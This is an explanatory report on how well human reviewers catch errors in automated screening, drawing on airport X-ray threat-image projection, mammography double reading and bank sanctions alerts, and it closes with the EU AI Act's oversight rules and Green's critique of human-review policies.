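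With about 100 planted images per screener, scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. By the formula they use, it would take about 170 images per screener to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The airport planted items in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a bank analyst would have to review about 3,450 alerts to see 100 planted ones, which is nearly 290 hours of work at five minutes per alert. A score for a whole team would be available much sooner.

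Reviewers can learn to recognise planted cases. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners judged that 34% of planted images looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger then tested 83 other screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) and found that threats badly aligned with the rest of the bag were easier to spot. They estimate that without such images the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so the flaw made screeners look only slightly better than they were. A bank's invented customers could be much easier to recognise if, for example, they had no payment history.

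It is less certain that planting helps people find real threats. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted long periods when targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right.

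*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers took 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms and became no better at telling bags with targets from bags without them. The bursts added 40% to the workload.

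Professionals seem to benefit more. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. They detected threats better in that set and in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Chen and Howe report that bursts made these screeners better at telling threats from harmless items, and similarly helped laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer. But they add that the effect fades within a few dozen cases, and routinely planting threats in 2.9% of bags still leaves them rare.

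The kind of planted case also matters. In Wolfe's experiments, people found more rare tools when other tools appeared often, but seeing water bottles often didn't help them find rare guns. Planting misspelled names may therefore do little to help an analyst notice a hidden owner.

Feedback on planted cases can help or harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which feedback on every case made both novices and experts require more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. But in a simulated mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. A bank that corrects its analysts only for needless escalations could also use planted cases to show them their misses, but exaggerating those misses would mean deceiving its staff.

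### Judging a case before seeing the advice

Reviewers can't copy the AI's judgement if they have to record their own before seeing it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites two studies in which recording a judgement first improved how people worked with an algorithm, and lists the method among promising ones that need more evaluation. Neither study involved rare targets or people trying to avoid detection.

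People can still defer to the machine after recording a first judgement, as some of the radiology residents described earlier did, but the record shows when they changed their answer. On planted cases, a bank can count how often analysts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice and how often good advice corrected them.

This method loses much of the time the AI would have saved, because analysts must examine every alert as if they had no help. They also still aren't fully independent of the screen, because they know it flagged every case in their queue. A bank could mix in a few unflagged customers, which would also serve as a small random audit.

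### A second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The value of a second reader depends on the rule for combining the readers' decisions. The table assumes that each reader misses 30% of real cases and wrongly upholds 1% of false alarms, and that readers err independently.

| Rule | Real cases missed | False alarms upheld |
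|---|---:|---:|
| One reader decides | 30% | 1% |
| Escalate if either of two readers would | 9% | 2% |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 22% | 0.03% |
| Escalate only if both readers would | 51% | 0.01% |

If readers always make the same mistakes, every row shows 30% and 1%, and extra readers add nothing. In Wolfe's experiments, which came close to this, two people searching the same images missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. The American mammography experiment is more encouraging, because several of the cancers missed in normal work were visible to every radiologist who read them later. But half the cases those radiologists read had cancer.

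A bank's two levels of review work like the arrangement in the last row of the table, because the level-2 investigator sees only the alerts that level 1 escalated. The second review removes false alarms but can't recover a real match that level 1 cleared. To recover such matches, a second analyst would have to read the same alerts without knowing the first analyst's decision, which would double the work.

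Chen and Howe compared double reading to the use of planted cases, keeping the workload about the same. Their participants, mostly students, looked for faint shapes that stood in for tumours and appeared in 4% of images. In double reading, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other method, one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted images, which raised the share of images containing a shape to 44%.

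In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, the planted cases probably raised the detection rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and the researchers advised against a clinical trial. Professionals might have done better, but the researchers saw no particular reason to expect it.

A bank may still accept more false alarms. Suppose planted cases cut the share of real alerts that its analysts wrongly clear from 30% to 12%, but raise the share of false alarms they uphold from 1% to 3%. For the hypothetical screen with 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, the bank would stop about 16 more dangerous customers and 200 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the harmless customers only wait another day, but probably not if they lose their accounts.

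### Caseloads and the quality of the queue

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but Buser notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which detection of planted items fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. The study used records from real checkpoints, so busy periods may have differed in other ways, such as more cluttered bags.

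Limiting caseloads is expensive. Cutting the limit from 100 alerts a day to 50 would double the time one analyst needs to review the hypothetical screen's 10,089 alerts, from about 100 working days to 200. Without more staff or fewer alerts, a limit creates a backlog. Forcing people to slow down didn't help in Wolfe's experiments, so breaks and shorter sessions may be a better use of the money than a minimum time per case.

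A stronger first stage reduces the workload and raises the share of alerts that are real. But even with the larger language models in the earlier bank example, only 1.8% of alerts were real. Real matches would then be about as rare as the tools in Fleck and Mitroff's hardest condition, where people missed up to 31% of them. Reviewers also can't recover real matches that the first stage wrongly removes.

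The best controlled evidence for sorting cases before people read them comes from the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists found more cancers while doing 44% less reading. Cancer occurred at its natural rate, but the trial tested sorting and AI advice together, so the improvement can't be credited to sorting alone.

### Checking cleared alerts again

A bank can also have someone re-examine a random sample of the alerts its analysts cleared. If the analysts wrongly cleared 27 of the 90 real alerts, about one cleared alert in 370 is a real match. Only about one in 100,000 of the customers the screen never flagged is dangerous, so checking cleared alerts would find far more misses than checking the same number of unflagged customers.

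A sample of 1,000 cleared alerts would contain about three real matches on average, with only a 6% chance of containing none. Reviewing the sample would take 83 hours at five minutes per alert. However, the second reviewer is looking for even rarer cases than the first, and may miss the same ones. Planting known matches in the sample would help show how far to trust a result of zero. Reviewers also need information the first analyst didn't have, such as a company's ownership records, to find matches that looked harmless in the original file.

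Chen and Howe's planted-case arrangement included a similar step, in which a second reviewer rechecked every target the first had rejected. Their results don't show how much this step contributed.

### Which records reveal a formality?

Very short review times, such as the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, are strong evidence that nobody examined the cases, but long review times are little evidence that the review was effective. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people who also saw planted cases took 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 14 seconds under double reading, but the evidence that they had become better at telling targets from distractors was weak.

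Override rates are harder to interpret, because a reviewer should seldom overrule a model that is usually right. Yet Green describes guidance from European and British data-protection authorities that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a model gives wrong advice on 20 of 1,000 alerts, and two analysts each overrule it 20 times, a rate of 2%. The first overrules exactly the 20 wrong recommendations and makes no mistakes. The second overrules 20 correct recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones, for 40 mistakes.

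Analysts could therefore easily meet a minimum override rate without improving anything. Green cites several studies in which people who overruled algorithms mostly made the results worse. A bank that tracks overrides should at least separate cases where the analyst cleared a harmless customer from those where the analyst caught a dangerous one.

The bank learns more from planted cases because it knows the right answers. To test for automation bias, it needs to include wrong advice with some of them, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their mammography experiment. It also needs to plant harmless cases, because an analyst who escalates everything would catch every planted match. Some systems for checked luggage can show screeners whole bags with nothing prohibited inside, according to Buser and colleagues.

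### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Requiring both to agree, as in the last row of the table above, protects people from false matches but misses more real ones.

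Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

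Article 14 probably won't cover most of the screens in the four settings. Annex III covers credit scoring but, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes, exempts AI that detects financial fraud. It also doesn't list sanctions checks, DNA orders or chatbot conversations. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is more relevant to banks. From July 2027, it will let them use AI in deciding whether to accept or refuse a customer only if the decision is subject to "meaningful human intervention".

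Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. EU aviation rules come closer, because they attach consequences to a screener's score on planted items.

### Can a requirement for human review make things worse?

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most of them rely on oversight that people can't dependably provide. Training and explicit instructions to check the machine don't eliminate automation bias, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

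He argues that these policies fail to help and also do harm. A promise that a person will make the final decision reassures the public about a system that might otherwise look too unreliable to use. When something goes wrong, managers and suppliers can blame that person. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a bad investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." By the chief's own account, the software was wrong 96% of the time. A precision of 4% would be good for a sanctions screen whose alerts each take five minutes to check, but it is far too low to justify an arrest.

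Supporters of human review can reply that a company can test its reviewers just as it tests its software. Airports do this every day, and Green himself wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show by experiment that people can oversee it. His point about asking people to correct a better predictor also applies less to a bank analyst who can see a birth date that the name-matching software never used, because the analyst doesn't have to be better than the software at the same task.

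This reply answers the charge that oversight is untested, but not all of Green's objections. He thinks some systems, including police facial recognition, would be unjust even if reviewers caught every error, and that effective review would make them harder to oppose. Few people object to sanctions screening on those grounds, so blame is the more pressing question for a bank. Testing can help with that too, because if a bank knows that its analysts miss 30% of planted matches and changes nothing, its managers can hardly blame the analyst who misses a real one.
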